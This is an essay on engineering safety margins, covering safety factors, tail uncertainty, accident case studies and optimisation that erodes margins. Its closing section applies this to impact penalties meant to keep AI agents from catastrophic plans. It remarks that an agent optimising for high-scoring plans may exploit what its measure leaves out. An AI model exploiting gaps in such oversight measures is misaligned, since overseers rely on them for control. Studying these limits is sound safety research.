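Specialists in structural reliability largely accept the facts behind this reply. According to *System Reliability*, human errors cause most structural failures, but the methods it describes leave them out, so the calculated failure probabilities are much smaller than the observed ones. *Fundamental Postulate in Structural Safety* proposes stating a structure's safety as two numbers, the theoretical failure probability and a measure of how prone the structure is to gross error. Merging them would mix a calculation with a judgement.

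Hansson's list doesn't show that extra strength is the right remedy for all five items on it. A beam with an expected load of 10 tonnes and a safety factor of 2 will hold if the engineer forgot 8 tonnes of load, but not if the engineer forgot 15. Independent checking would probably catch both mistakes. Extra steel also doesn't help against a failure mechanism that has nothing to do with strength.

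### When data leave the tails open

Even the first two sources are harder to quantify than they look, because structures fail at rare extremes, in the tails of a distribution. The available measurements often fit two distributions equally well, and the two agree in the middle but differ greatly in the tails. Hansson calls this *distribution arbitrariness*, a term he takes from the Danish engineer Ove Ditlevsen.

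The gamma and lognormal distributions, which engineers use for quantities that can't be negative, show the size of the effect. Here both have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20.

| Load | Gamma | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| Level that 1 load in 20 exceeds | 135 | 136 |
| Chance of exceeding 200 | 3.5 in 100,000 | 16 in 100,000 |
| Chance of exceeding 250 | 0.02 in a million | 1.1 in a million |

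An engineer with fifty measurements could not tell which of the two distributions the loads follow, yet a structure that fails at a load of 250 is about 50 times as likely to collapse under one as under the other. In *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making*, Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell (1979) found that this problem is worst when engineers demand high reliability and have little information. They attributed it to trying to choose a distribution from physical and statistical evidence alone.

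A real load may also depart from every textbook curve. Ben-Haim (1994), in *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability*, considers a tube that bursts when the pressure inside it gets too high. Suppose an engineer assumes that pressure follows an exponential distribution, in which higher values are steadily rarer, with a mean of 1 unit. A wall that bursts at 13.8 units then has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But suppose the true distribution has a small extra lump of probability, 9 in a million, just above 13.8. The lump raises the mean by only about 0.01 per cent, and the engineer would need around 100,000 readings to expect a single one that high, yet the tube is ten times as likely to burst as the engineer calculated. (Ben-Haim also gets a tenfold rise, but with a lump that starts at 4 units. The formula used there holds only for a tube that bursts at or below the pressure where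 the lump starts, so the lump has to be higher for the example to work.)

If the lump thins out at the rate Ben-Haim assumes, a wall about 9 per cent thicker brings the chance of bursting back to one in a million. A little extra metal therefore makes up for a tenfold error in the probability, an error that no affordable test would have revealed. But a lump at 30 units would burst even a tube with a wall twice as thick as the original.

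The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international group that publishes a model code for probabilistic design, standardises the type of probability distribution engineers use. According to JCSS's *Annex D*, determining the right type would take unrealistic amounts of data, and results may be very sensitive to the choice. Under JCSS's *Reliability*, engineers who depart from the standard types must test their choice against representative observations. Standardising makes comparisons between designs fair, but the resulting probability partly reflects the convention.

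The committee still prefers its method to safety factors chosen without probabilities, because engineers have to use judgement either way and a probabilistic method makes that judgement explicit and limits its influence. *Annex D* also treats a structure's failure probability as a degree of belief rather than an observable frequency. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that engineers still disagree about what the term means after more than 50 years of using it. The paper explains that engineers often call these probabilities nominal because the values depend on a model and on the available observations.

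### The probability of being wrong

Hansson's best-known example is a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A probabilistic risk analysis, which estimates the likelihood and harm of failures, puts the chance of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The Titanic's hull had sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and the ship carried lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

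Bayesians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief, have an obvious answer. If the analysis may be wrong, they can give that possibility a probability too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, do this for global catastrophes. If p is the chance of catastrophe when the argument behind an estimate is sound, q the chance when it is flawed, and f the chance of a flaw, the overall chance is:

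$$(1 - f)\,p + f\,q$$

When a report gives the chance of catastrophe as one in a billion, that figure applies only if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

Putting the chance that an argument is flawed at one in a thousand may well be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. They also cite hospital studies suggesting that staff get the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of drug administrations, even though patients' lives can depend on it.

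Uncertainty can in general lower an estimate of catastrophe as well as raise it, but when the starting estimate is one in a billion, nearly any correction raises it. Ord and colleagues also apply the argument to their own method. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that their method is mistaken and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the same reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared might destroy the Earth. Most of whatever risk remained was the chance of a flaw in the safety assessment.

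The formula can be applied to Hansson's ship. Suppose lifeboats cost 10 million dollars over the ship's life and would save 1,000 people if it sank. If the analysis puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 100,000, the lifeboats save 0.01 lives on average, at a cost of 1 billion dollars per life. But if there is a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 10 chance that the ship sinks in that case, the overall chance of sinking rises to about 1 in 1,000 and the cost per life falls to about 10 million dollars. If the chance of sinking given a flaw is only 1 in 1,000, the cost per life is about 500 million dollars.

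A Bayesian can therefore justify the lifeboats within probability theory, but the decision now depends almost entirely on two guesses. Improving the analysis until it gave a chance of 1 in a million would barely change the 10 million. A narrower version of Hansson's claim that a calculation can't correct for its own errors still holds, and Ord and colleagues agree with it. No argument can fully allow for its own flaws, so somebody has to estimate them from outside the argument.

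In the formula, better analysis lowers p and independent checking lowers f. Spare strength can lower q, the chance of disaster when the analysis is wrong, provided the unforeseen problem is one that strength helps against. Ord and colleagues call q the hardest term to estimate, but engineers can lower it without knowing its value. This seems to be the best justification for a safety factor whose size nobody can derive.

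### Using both

*Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) concludes that probabilistic design and safety factors complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is useful for setting priorities and comparing the effects of safety measures. But in most applications, uncertainty prevents it from giving an objective probability of failure, and engineers need safety factors for dangers that can't be assigned a meaningful probability.

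Vrouwenvelder writes that the Bayesian approach should in principle be able to deal with all the uncertainties, including those that engineers now leave to quality control and to designs that survive local damage. He suggests that a reasonable estimate of how often such damage occurs could bring it into the cost calculation. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues assume a probability of damage, then choose the number and size of a structure's parts to minimise the total expected cost. Their method can account for damage from hazards that nobody has modelled, but someone must first supply the probability.

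Safety factors are only one kind of protection. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles from the literature into four classes. *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard, for example by replacing a flammable material with one that doesn't burn. *Safety reserves* include safety factors and margins. *Safe fail* covers systems that fail harmlessly, such as a train with a "dead man's handle" that stops it when the driver falls asleep. *Procedural safeguards* cover what people do, such as training and maintenance. In the *Handbook of Safety Principles* (2018), Doorn and Hansson's chapter on factors and margins still appears under safety reserves, next to chapters on successive barriers. An engineer who doubts a calculation therefore often has options other than making the structure stronger.

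### A method for deciding

*Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* (Clausen and Cantwell, 2007) starts from the rule that drivers should stay at least three seconds behind the car in front. Nobody derives the three seconds from probabilities and the value of arriving early. Two seconds would leave too little time for people with slow reactions, four would add safety that drivers don't need, and 2.9999 would be hard to use.

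Philosophers distinguish a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an action right, from a decision method, which is a procedure for choosing an action. Many who think the right action is the one with the highest expected utility (the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) don't think drivers should calculate it on the motorway. Clausen and Cantwell treat safety factors as decision methods. If they are right, a factor needs to produce acceptable decisions when people apply it with the time and information they have, but engineers don't need to derive its size.

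Experience can show whether a safety factor works. Clausen and Cantwell compare the way some factors developed to a blindfolded person looking for the highest point in a hilly landscape by feeling the slope at each step. Engineers have adjusted these factors a little at a time in response to accidents and research. The current value may be a good one even though the reasons for each adjustment are lost, but without those reasons nobody can check the adjustments. Clausen and Cantwell have no answer to how much data should persuade engineers to replace such a factor with a calculated one.

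An example from toxicology shows how a traditional safety factor can go wrong. To find a safe dose for people, toxicologists commonly divide the dose that did no harm to animals by 10, on the assumption that less is always safer. In an invented study, 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not harm rats, so by this rule any dose below 0.4 is safe for people. But a statistical analysis of the same data puts the highest harmless dose for people anywhere between about 0.15 and 33. Although the rule looks cautious, it counts doses between about 0.15 and 0.4 as safe when the data don't rule out harm.

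#### Is "safe enough" coherent?

Someone who follows a safety factor rule stops adding strength once the structure meets the required factor. The economist Herbert Simon called this *satisficing*, taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. Clausen and Cantwell take seriously an objection by the philosopher Henry Richardson. If an option's value includes everything that matters, then a person who knowingly picks a worse option because it is good enough isn't acting intelligibly. If value leaves something out, such as cost, then accepting less of it in exchange for something else is an ordinary trade-off, and satisficing is not a distinct kind of choice.

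Safety factors fit the second case. The designer satisfices on safety alone, then turns to cost or weight. Clausen and Cantwell find this form of the rule particularly useful where people can't easily compare the values at stake, such as health and money. Richardson would rightly call it a banal trade-off, but an engineer can accept that.

More practically, such a rule ignores any strength above the threshold. Suppose three beams have safety factors of 1.8, 2.0 and 2.6 and cost 1,000, 1,200 and 1,210. A designer who needs a factor of at least 2 and then minimises cost picks the second beam, giving up the much stronger third beam to save 10. Probabilistic codes can have the same defect. The Eurocode sets a standard target of 3.8 for the reliability index over a 50-year life, and Vrouwenvelder points out that this target ignores the cost of extra safety, although under the theory it should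 account for it.

One alternative is the rule, which originated in Britain, that operators should make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". *Contributions to risk management* describes the rule as requiring them to take a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. This would favour the third beam. *Contributions to risk management* also criticises analysts who use the rule for tending to judge each measure in isolation and overlook offsetting effects.

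### Values inside the number

A safety factor combines an estimate of how wrong engineers' load predictions may be with a judgement about how much a failure would matter. Clausen and Cantwell find the same kind of judgement in toxicology, where a safe dose is defined as one "unlikely" to cause "appreciable" risk. What counts as unlikely or appreciable depends on what people are willing to accept, yet the calculation is treated as pure science. A critic would rather have scientists estimate the probability of harm and let someone accountable decide what probability is acceptable.

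Partial factors go some way towards this. Some codes have a separate factor for the safety class of a structure, which depends on how much time people spend in or near it. An explicit target probability goes further, but the two steps are hard to separate completely when committees set the target by calibrating it against older designs. *Annex D* describes one interpretation on which two codes are equivalent if one assumes larger standard deviations and permits a correspondingly higher failure probability, because both lead to the same structures. On that interpretation, the target has no meaning apart from the assumptions behind it, so a politician who approved the number would not know what risk it allowed.

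Any decision made on incomplete evidence requires a value judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives the example of an aircraft engine with a suspected defect. The airline risks either delaying a sound aircraft or flying a faulty one. Scientific standards of proof guard mainly against false alarms, so they would favour flying. Grounding the aircraft means judging that a missed defect is worse than a needless delay. The critic is right that such judgements should be visible, and a single factor that combines everything shows them poorly.

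### Money that could save lives elsewhere

In Hansson's example, the economists who object to the lifeboats have a moral argument that the same money could save more people if spent another way. This argument applies to every safety margin, since extra steel and extra fuel cost money too.

Part of the reply is that the cost per life depends on the probability. For the lifeboats it ranged from 10 million to 1,000 million dollars, depending on how much doubt the analyst allowed for, so the comparison with other uses of the money is only as reliable as the guess about the analysis. A second reply is that some people want to avoid large disasters even if more people die on average. Compare a 1 in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected number of deaths is 0.001 in the first case and 0.0005 in the second. If every death counts equally and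 the deaths add up, maximising expected utility requires choosing the second, but the *Risk* entry treats preferring the first as a reasonable form of caution. A defender of expected utility could count fifty deaths at once as more than fifty times as bad as one, but would then have to say how much worse.

The strength of the objection also depends on where the savings would go. A shipowner who saves money by leaving out lifeboats will probably not spend it on saving lives elsewhere, but a health ministry that spends less on one safety programme may well spend more on another. The objection is therefore stronger against public spending than against requirements on private firms. It is strongest where engineers know the loads so well that a safety factor has little uncertainty left to cover. The engineers who lightened the Space Shuttle's fuel tank knew the loads from its steady thrust this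 well, and they lowered the factor.

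## How do engineering margins fail?

Accident inquiries describe four ways that margins failed when engineers knew less than they thought. Some structures broke by a mechanism that their safety factor did not cover, and some plants faced events larger than their design basis. In other cases, officials claimed a margin that did not exist, or designers gradually used up a real one. One accident can fall into several of these categories.

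### Strong against the wrong thing

#### Tacoma Narrows

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened in July 1940 and collapsed four months later in a wind of about 42 miles per hour. According to STRUCTURE magazine, its designers had allowed for winds of 120 miles per hour. The steady force of the wind rises with the square of its speed, so on the day of the collapse it was only about an eighth of what they had allowed for.

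Griggs (2022) reprints the conclusions of the three engineers the federal government appointed to investigate. They praised the materials and workmanship and judged that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces, including wind, that designers usually considered. It collapsed because the wind made it oscillate, and because it was far more flexible than any other long suspension bridge.

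Early that morning the deck rose and fell in waves. Then a clamp on the north cable slipped and the deck began to twist, tilting the roadway up to 45 degrees each way about 12 times a minute. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, a history by the state's transport department (WSDOT), explains that as the deck twisted, the air flowing round it formed swirls that pushed it further in the direction it was already moving. The deck's own motion was producing the forces on it, an instability engineers call flutter. Experts still disagree about some of the details.

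Extra strength does little against a force like this. A swinging structure loses some energy on each cycle through friction in its joints and materials. If the wind adds more energy than that, each swing is larger than the one before. If the swings grow by 5 per cent per cycle, a deck twice as strong would last only about 14 cycles longer, or a little over a minute at 12 cycles a minute. At Tacoma, though, the twisting stopped growing before the deck broke, and the bridge lasted about an hour. Stiffness, weight and shape determine whether the swings grow at all. The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep instead of solid girders 8 feet deep, and gratings in the roadway let the wind through.

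An ordinary, more generous design would probably have survived. Clark Eldridge, a state engineer, had first proposed trusses 25 feet deep, and WSDOT reports that leading bridge engineers who have studied his plan think the bridge would still be standing if it had been built that way. The deeper trusses would have stiffened the deck, which happened to be what it needed. Stronger cables would not have helped in the same way.

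#### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service in May 1952. It flew so high that its cabin had to be kept at 8.25 pounds per square inch above the pressure outside. Regulations required the cabin to withstand twice this working pressure before its material reached breaking point. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) records that de Havilland designed for 2.5 times the working pressure and tested to 2 times. The company, the regulators and other experts believed that a cabin that survived the test undamaged would not fail from fatigue in service.

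In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba after 1,290 pressurised flights, and in April another broke up near Naples after 900. De Havilland had expected the aircraft to last about 10,000 flights. Investigators put a third Comet in a water tank and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. It burst at the corner of a window after about 3,060 cycles, counting its earlier flights.

De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, in a metal that broke at about 65,000, which gives a safety factor of about 2.3. But the calculation averaged the stress over a strip two or three inches wide. Measurements close to the edge suggested 43,000, which cuts the factor to about 1.5. A single application of that stress does no visible harm, but repeating it on every flight drastically shortens the life of the metal.

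The company had also run a fatigue test in 1953, in which a section of cabin survived about 16,000 cycles. But engineers had earlier pressurised the same section to twice the working level. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a case study by the American aviation regulator, explains that this overload cold-worked the metal at the window corners, which made it more resistant to fatigue. Production aircraft had never had that treatment, so the test that demonstrated a margin against bursting had made the fatigue test misleading. In 1956 British rules began to require a fatigue test on a cabin that had not been used for strength tests.

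Even a test of a representative specimen would have been weaker evidence than the company thought. The court's expert advisers expected structures built to the same drawings to differ by at least 9 to 1 in the number of cycles they survived at high stress. Compared with that variation, a single specimen lasting 16,000 cycles, 1.6 times the planned life of 10,000, leaves a small margin. The court nonetheless found that de Havilland had followed good engineering practice for the time.

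### An event beyond the design basis

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut the outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started. Sea walls stopped the first tsunami wave, but about ten minutes later a second reached 14 to 15 metres. According to the IAEA, the walls' design height was 5.5 metres.

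The water cut off generator power to five of the plant's six reactors. Batteries were supposed to last eight hours if the generators failed, but the flood also disabled the batteries of three reactors, and operators had no procedure for losing both. The fuel in three reactors melted. One generator at Unit 6 kept working because it was cooled by air instead of seawater and its equipment stood on higher ground. It supplied enough power to keep Units 5 and 6 safe.

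The earthquake had also exceeded the design basis. The American Nuclear Society's *Comparison of the Earthquake and Tsunami to Design Basis in Japan* lists accelerations up to about 25 per cent above it, yet the plant's safety systems worked until the tsunami arrived. Four years earlier, another earthquake shook Unit 4 of the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant about two and a half times as hard as its design basis, and the reactor shut down safely. The table gives accelerations in gal (cm/s²).

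| Plant and hazard | Design basis | Observed | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa Unit 4, shaking, 2007 | 194 gal | 492 gal | 2.5 | Safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daiichi Unit 2, shaking, 2011 | 438 gal | 550 gal | 1.3 | Safety systems worked |
| Onagawa, tsunami, 2011 | 13.6 m | 13 m | 0.96 | Safe shutdown |
| Fukushima Daiichi, tsunami, 2011 | 5.7 m | 14–15 m | 2.5–2.6 | Three meltdowns |

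One plant stayed safe through shaking at 2.5 times its design basis, but a flood at 2.5 times the design basis wrecked another. Engineers add reserve at several steps when they design structures to withstand shaking, and steel can bend a good deal before it breaks. Flooding has a cliff edge, meaning that a small rise in water level can cause a sudden jump in damage.

With a safety factor of 2 on tsunami height, the Fukushima plant would have been built for 11.4 metres and would still have flooded. At Onagawa, the wave came within about 5 per cent of the design height, and the plant withstood it. The planners there had started from roughly the right wave height, which mattered far more than the size of any added margin.

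Before 2011, people had already considered the possibility of a tsunami larger than the plant's design basis. The American Nuclear Society notes the debate over why the plant's planners left out historical evidence going back about 1,000 years. TEPCO, the plant's operator, has described a trial calculation it made in 2008, after a government earthquake body published a new opinion in 2002. The calculation gave a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the site, but the company had not raised its defences by 2011. The International Business Times reports that the IAEA criticised TEPCO for failing to act on warnings.

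### A margin that did not exist

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed these joints, and gas had damaged some of them on earlier flights. On a flight a year earlier, it had eroded one ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when engineers cut it a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three.

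Before the Challenger accident, NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three for the space shuttle's O-rings because the erosion seen on an earlier flight was only a third as deep as the cut needed to make a ring fail in a test. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, called this "a strange use of the engineer's term" in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. If a new bridge carries its expected load and a crack runs a third of the way through a beam, the bridge has no safety factor of three. The design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked. The O-rings were not designed to erode either, so any erosion meant that the joint was working in a way its designers did not understand.

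A safety factor should compare a part's capacity with the worst damage engineers have reason to expect, but the supposed factor of 3 compared the ring's capacity with the worst damage anyone had seen. The engineers had no good basis for predicting that worst case. Their erosion model was a curve fitted to data, and some data points were twice as high as the curve. Doubling the erosion cuts the factor to 1.5, even before allowing for the strength of the gas jet, which depended on unpredictable holes in the putty that shielded the ring.

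Gas had also blown past O-rings that had eroded little or not at all, so erosion was not the only way the joint could fail. Challenger's launch was 15 °F colder than any before it, and the commission concluded that cold had left the rubber too stiff to spring back and seal the gap. Even a genuine safety factor of three against erosion would not have protected the joint from this effect of the cold.

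Feynman found the same overconfidence in the estimates for the whole vehicle. Working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at around 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs.

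Before Challenger's last flight, Shuttles had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle, which was too few flights to settle the question. By the same reasoning that leads nuclear analysts to use 59 computer runs, 24 successes rule out only loss rates above about 12 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### Margins spent on success

Engineers can also start with a real margin and then reduce it. Feynman described this happening with the turbine blades of the Shuttle's main engines. The original rule seems to have required two sample engines to run for twice the time that NASA wanted to certify. The engineers replaced parts so often that they began to apply the rule to components instead of whole engines. Then cracks appeared in some blades after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, and NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds.

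The 1,900-second limit did not include a safety factor of 2, because a crack had already appeared at 1,900 seconds. Defenders of the limit pointed out that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds, twice the limit, without cracks. But two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks as early as 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that only a complete fracture counted as failure, so the old criteria still held. Feynman accepted that this might be right, since three engines had run for long periods with cracked blades that did not break, but nobody had shown that a crack would always grow slowly enough.

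#### The Quebec Bridge

The Quebec Bridge over the St Lawrence River lost its safety margin in several steps. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet and allowed higher stresses in the steel than established practice did. The designers kept using the weight they had estimated for the shorter span. An inspector's check later raised the estimate from about 62 million pounds to 73 million, but workers had already fabricated much of the steel. Cooper judged that the extra weight raised the stresses by 7 to 10 per cent and let the work go on.

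The Quebec Bridge collapsed during construction on 29 August 1907, killing 75 workers. A royal commission blamed the defective design of the large compression members near the main pier. It also found that the designers had underestimated the bridge's weight so badly that the bridge would have had to be condemned even if those members had been sound.

Each reduction in a safety margin can look acceptable to someone who assumes the full margin is still there. Suppose a design starts with a safety factor of 2. Raising the permitted stress by 20 per cent lowers the factor to 1.67, and a load 10 per cent heavier than planned then lowers it to 1.52. If two people make these changes separately, each may think they are using a small part of the margin, but together they use almost half of it.

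#### Ever more slender bridges

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge followed decades in which designers made the decks of suspension bridges steadily shallower. From the first decade of the twentieth century, they used deflection theory, which accounts for the way loaded cables change shape. The theory was sound for traffic loads, and it showed that decks needed less stiffening than older methods implied.

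American Heritage's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Falling Down* gives an old rule of thumb that a suspension bridge's span should be no more than 150 times the depth of its stiffening structure. The ratio was 40 for the Williamsburg Bridge (1903), 168 for the Golden Gate Bridge (1937) and 209 for the Bronx-Whitestone Bridge (1939). Eldridge's plan for Tacoma had a ratio of 112. Leon Moisseiff, a leading consultant and an expert in suspension bridge theory, argued for girders 8 feet deep, which gave a ratio of 350. The state's chief engineer objected, but the federal agency paying for most of the project sided with Moisseiff, whose version cut the cost from $11 million to $6.4 million.

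Wind had destroyed suspension bridges before. Griggs (2022) lists several, including the Wheeling Bridge of 1849, and notes that the engineering literature covered them well. But by WSDOT's account, the last major collapse had happened five decades earlier, and leading designers had come to attribute such failures to heavy traffic and poor workmanship. John Roebling had deliberately made the Brooklyn Bridge stable in wind. Later designers saw that stiff, heavy decks were stronger than traffic required, and removed stiffness and weight that had been protecting the bridges from wind.

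In 1977 Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker pointed out that major bridge failures had come roughly every 30 years since the 1840s, each in a type of bridge that designers had gradually extended beyond its early successes. Five or so collapses are too few to establish a regular interval, but gradual extension is a plausible mechanism of failure. A standing bridge shows that its strength has exceeded its loads so far, but not by how much. An effect that is negligible in a short, heavy bridge can become dominant in a long, light one, and the record of the shorter bridges won't reveal it.

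Engineers based many good safety factors largely on past success, including the 1.5 for aircraft and the partial factors in building codes. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows and Quebec bridges, which collapsed, also relied on past success, but their designs went beyond the range it covered.

### Margins removed by optimisation

Designers sometimes remove a margin just by looking for the best design, without any pressure from managers or budgets. Two results, one about structures and one about automatic control, show how this can happen.

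#### Buckling in two ways at once

A thin-walled square tube standing upright under a load can buckle in two ways. The whole column can bow sideways, or its walls can ripple. With a fixed amount of metal, a wider tube resists bowing better but has thinner walls, which ripple sooner. The load needed to bow the column rises with the square of the tube's width, while the load needed to ripple the walls falls with the fourth power of the width. If both loads are 100 at a certain width, nearby widths compare as follows.

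| Relative width | Load that bows the column | Load that ripples the walls | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81 | 152 | 81 |
| 0.95 | 90 | 123 | 90 |
| 1.00 | 100 | 100 | **100** |
| 1.05 | 110 | 82 | 82 |
| 1.10 | 121 | 68 | 68 |

On this calculation, the best tube would buckle both ways at the same load. If one load is lower, the designer can usually improve the tube by redistributing metal to raise it.

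The calculation assumes a perfect tube, but real walls always have small flaws. In his 1945 thesis, the Dutch engineer Warner Koiter worked out how such flaws reduce the buckling load. In the sensitive cases he described, the loss of strength grows with the square root of the flaw's size, or with its two-thirds power. Under the square-root rule, a flaw a hundredth as large still causes a tenth of the strength loss, so careful manufacturing helps less than one would hope.

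Michael Thompson and W. J. Supple applied this kind of analysis to optimised structures in *Erosion of Optimum Designs by Compound Branching Phenomena* (1973). Two ways of buckling that are each fairly tolerant of flaws can become very sensitive to them when they coincide, because each makes the other worse. In the tube, a wall that has begun to ripple carries less of any added load, so the column bows more easily. The bowing compresses one wall more, which makes it ripple more. Flaws therefore cause the greatest loss of strength in the design that looked best. The tube of width 1.00 may still be the strongest of the five, but its lead is much smaller than in the table.

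Thin cylinders, such as rocket bodies, are an extreme case because they can buckle in many ways at nearly the same load. In its 1968 design guide, NASA told engineers to count on only about 22 per cent of the theoretical strength for a cylinder whose radius is 1,000 times its wall thickness.

The result also undermines the practice of giving each failure mechanism its own safety factor, because a tube with a factor of 2 against bowing and 2 against rippling may have a factor of less than 2 against both together.

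#### Controllers with no guaranteed margin

An automatic controller, such as an autopilot, measures how far a system has strayed from where it should be and issues corrections. Its margin is how much the real system can differ from the designer's model before the corrections make the system unstable. One common measure, the gain margin, covers errors in how strongly the system responds. If an aircraft's control surfaces respond 10 per cent more strongly than the model predicts, each correction is 10 per cent too large, but the aircraft should remain stable.

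In the 1960s engineers developed linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a method for designing optimal controllers. It assumes a linear model with random disturbances and noisy measurements, and finds the controller that minimises the average of the squared errors plus the squared control effort. The controller has an estimator, which infers the system's state from the measurements, and a regulator, which chooses the correction.

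A linear-quadratic controller that measures the whole state directly is guaranteed a large margin: it stays stable if the response is anything from half the modelled strength upwards. *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, published by John Doyle in 1978, showed that no margin is guaranteed when the controller relies on an optimal estimate of the state instead.

Doyle proved this with a small example, a system with two state variables. Let f measure how strongly the regulator reacts, d how strongly the estimator reacts to new measurements, and m the real response as a multiple of the modelled one, so that m = 1 means the model is exactly right. The system can be stable only if

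$$1 - \frac{f + d - 4}{2fd} < m < 1 + \frac{1}{fd}$$

With f and d both equal to 10, the system is stable only if m is between 0.92 and 1.01, so a response just over 1 per cent stronger than the model predicts makes it unstable. With both equal to 100, the upper limit is 1.0001. The optimal values of f and d grow without limit as the designer puts more weight on accuracy and assumes larger disturbances relative to the measurement noise, so the margin can be arbitrarily small.

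The estimator uses the model to predict the effect of each correction. If the model is slightly wrong, so is the prediction, and a controller that reacts very strongly amplifies the error. The optimisation did not prevent this, because the quantity it minimised was calculated as if the model were correct.

Many LQG controllers have adequate margins, and an engineer can check any particular one. Engineers can also give up some performance to restore the margin, and later methods, called robust control, account for model errors from the start. Doyle's result means only that being optimal for the model does not by itself protect a controller against errors in that model.

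In both examples, the optimum lay where what the calculation left out, a bent wall or an inaccurate model, did the most harm. The designers could test the result before using it, which is less dangerous than having an AI agent search for high-scoring plans and then carry them out.

### When the reserve worked

Inquiries investigate collapses, so their reports contain little about structures that a margin saved. The Brooklyn Bridge is one of the better-documented rescues. In 1878 its engineers discovered that a contractor had been passing off rejected wire as good, and that workers had already spun much of it into the main cables, where it had to stay. Washington Roebling, the chief engineer, had planned for cables about six times as strong as necessary, a margin nobody had chosen with fraud in mind. Accounts put the remaining safety factor at four or five. Workers added about 150 good wires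 to each cable, and the bridge still carries traffic.

*Risk Analysis in Civil Engineering* calculates how a similar mistake affects a steel member. With the right steel, the chance of failure is about 1 in 800. If a builder uses the next grade down, whose mean strength is about a quarter lower, the chance rises to about 1 in 6. That is far too high, but most such members would still hold because designers included a reserve for ordinary variation. If both grades were 10 per cent stronger, the chance of failure with the wrong one would fall to about 1 in 17.

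Human error causes most actual collapses, and the same work concludes that slightly larger partial factors would not have prevented the majority. In a study of 120 building failures, over 60 per cent resulted from a lack of experience among the people involved. In about half, the main cause was that someone had not understood the relevant design concepts. The recommendation is to spend more on checking and inspection.

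This is good advice about additional spending, but it does not show that the existing reserve achieves little, because the sample contains only structures in which the reserve was not enough. If 600 members contain the wrong grade of steel, about 500 will stand and probably attract no attention, while investigators study the 100 that fell. A proper test would also count errors in standing buildings, but few people look for errors in buildings that show no problems.

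Reserves helped when the load was higher or the strength lower than expected, as with bad wire, the wrong steel and violent shaking, even though nobody had predicted the particular cause. The failures at Tacoma, in the Comet and at Fukushima depended on the flow of air round a deck, the number of flights and the height of the electrical equipment, none of which the reserve changed. Doubling the margin would have made little difference at Tacoma or Fukushima. It might have delayed the cracks in the Comet, since lower stress slows fatigue, and in 1953 the British regulator was already suggesting that window frames might need to withstand three times the working pressure.

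Engineers have therefore mostly responded to newly discovered failure mechanisms by adding a specific check, and only sometimes by raising the safety factor. The American government now requires wind-tunnel analysis for bridges built with federal money. Aircraft designers have come to assume that cracks will occur, and they make structures that can carry the load until an inspector finds the cracks.

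## How does an impact penalty leave a margin?

An impact penalty leaves a margin when every catastrophic plan has far more measured impact than some plan that does the job. The designer can then set the impact allowance, R, between the two, high enough for the agent to be useful but too low for a catastrophe to be worth its penalty. Whether a gap between them exists depends on how the designer measures impact. Alexander Turner, who led the work on one of the main measures, has worked out how wide the gap must be.

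### Two measures of impact

Both of the best-known measures ignore which objects an agent has moved and look at what it could still do afterwards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, count the situations that an action puts out of reach. They call a complete description of the agent's surroundings a state, and compare the current state s with a baseline state b, the one the world would otherwise be in:

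$$\text{impact}(s, b) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x \in S} \max\big(\rho(b, x) - \rho(s, x),\ 0\big)$$

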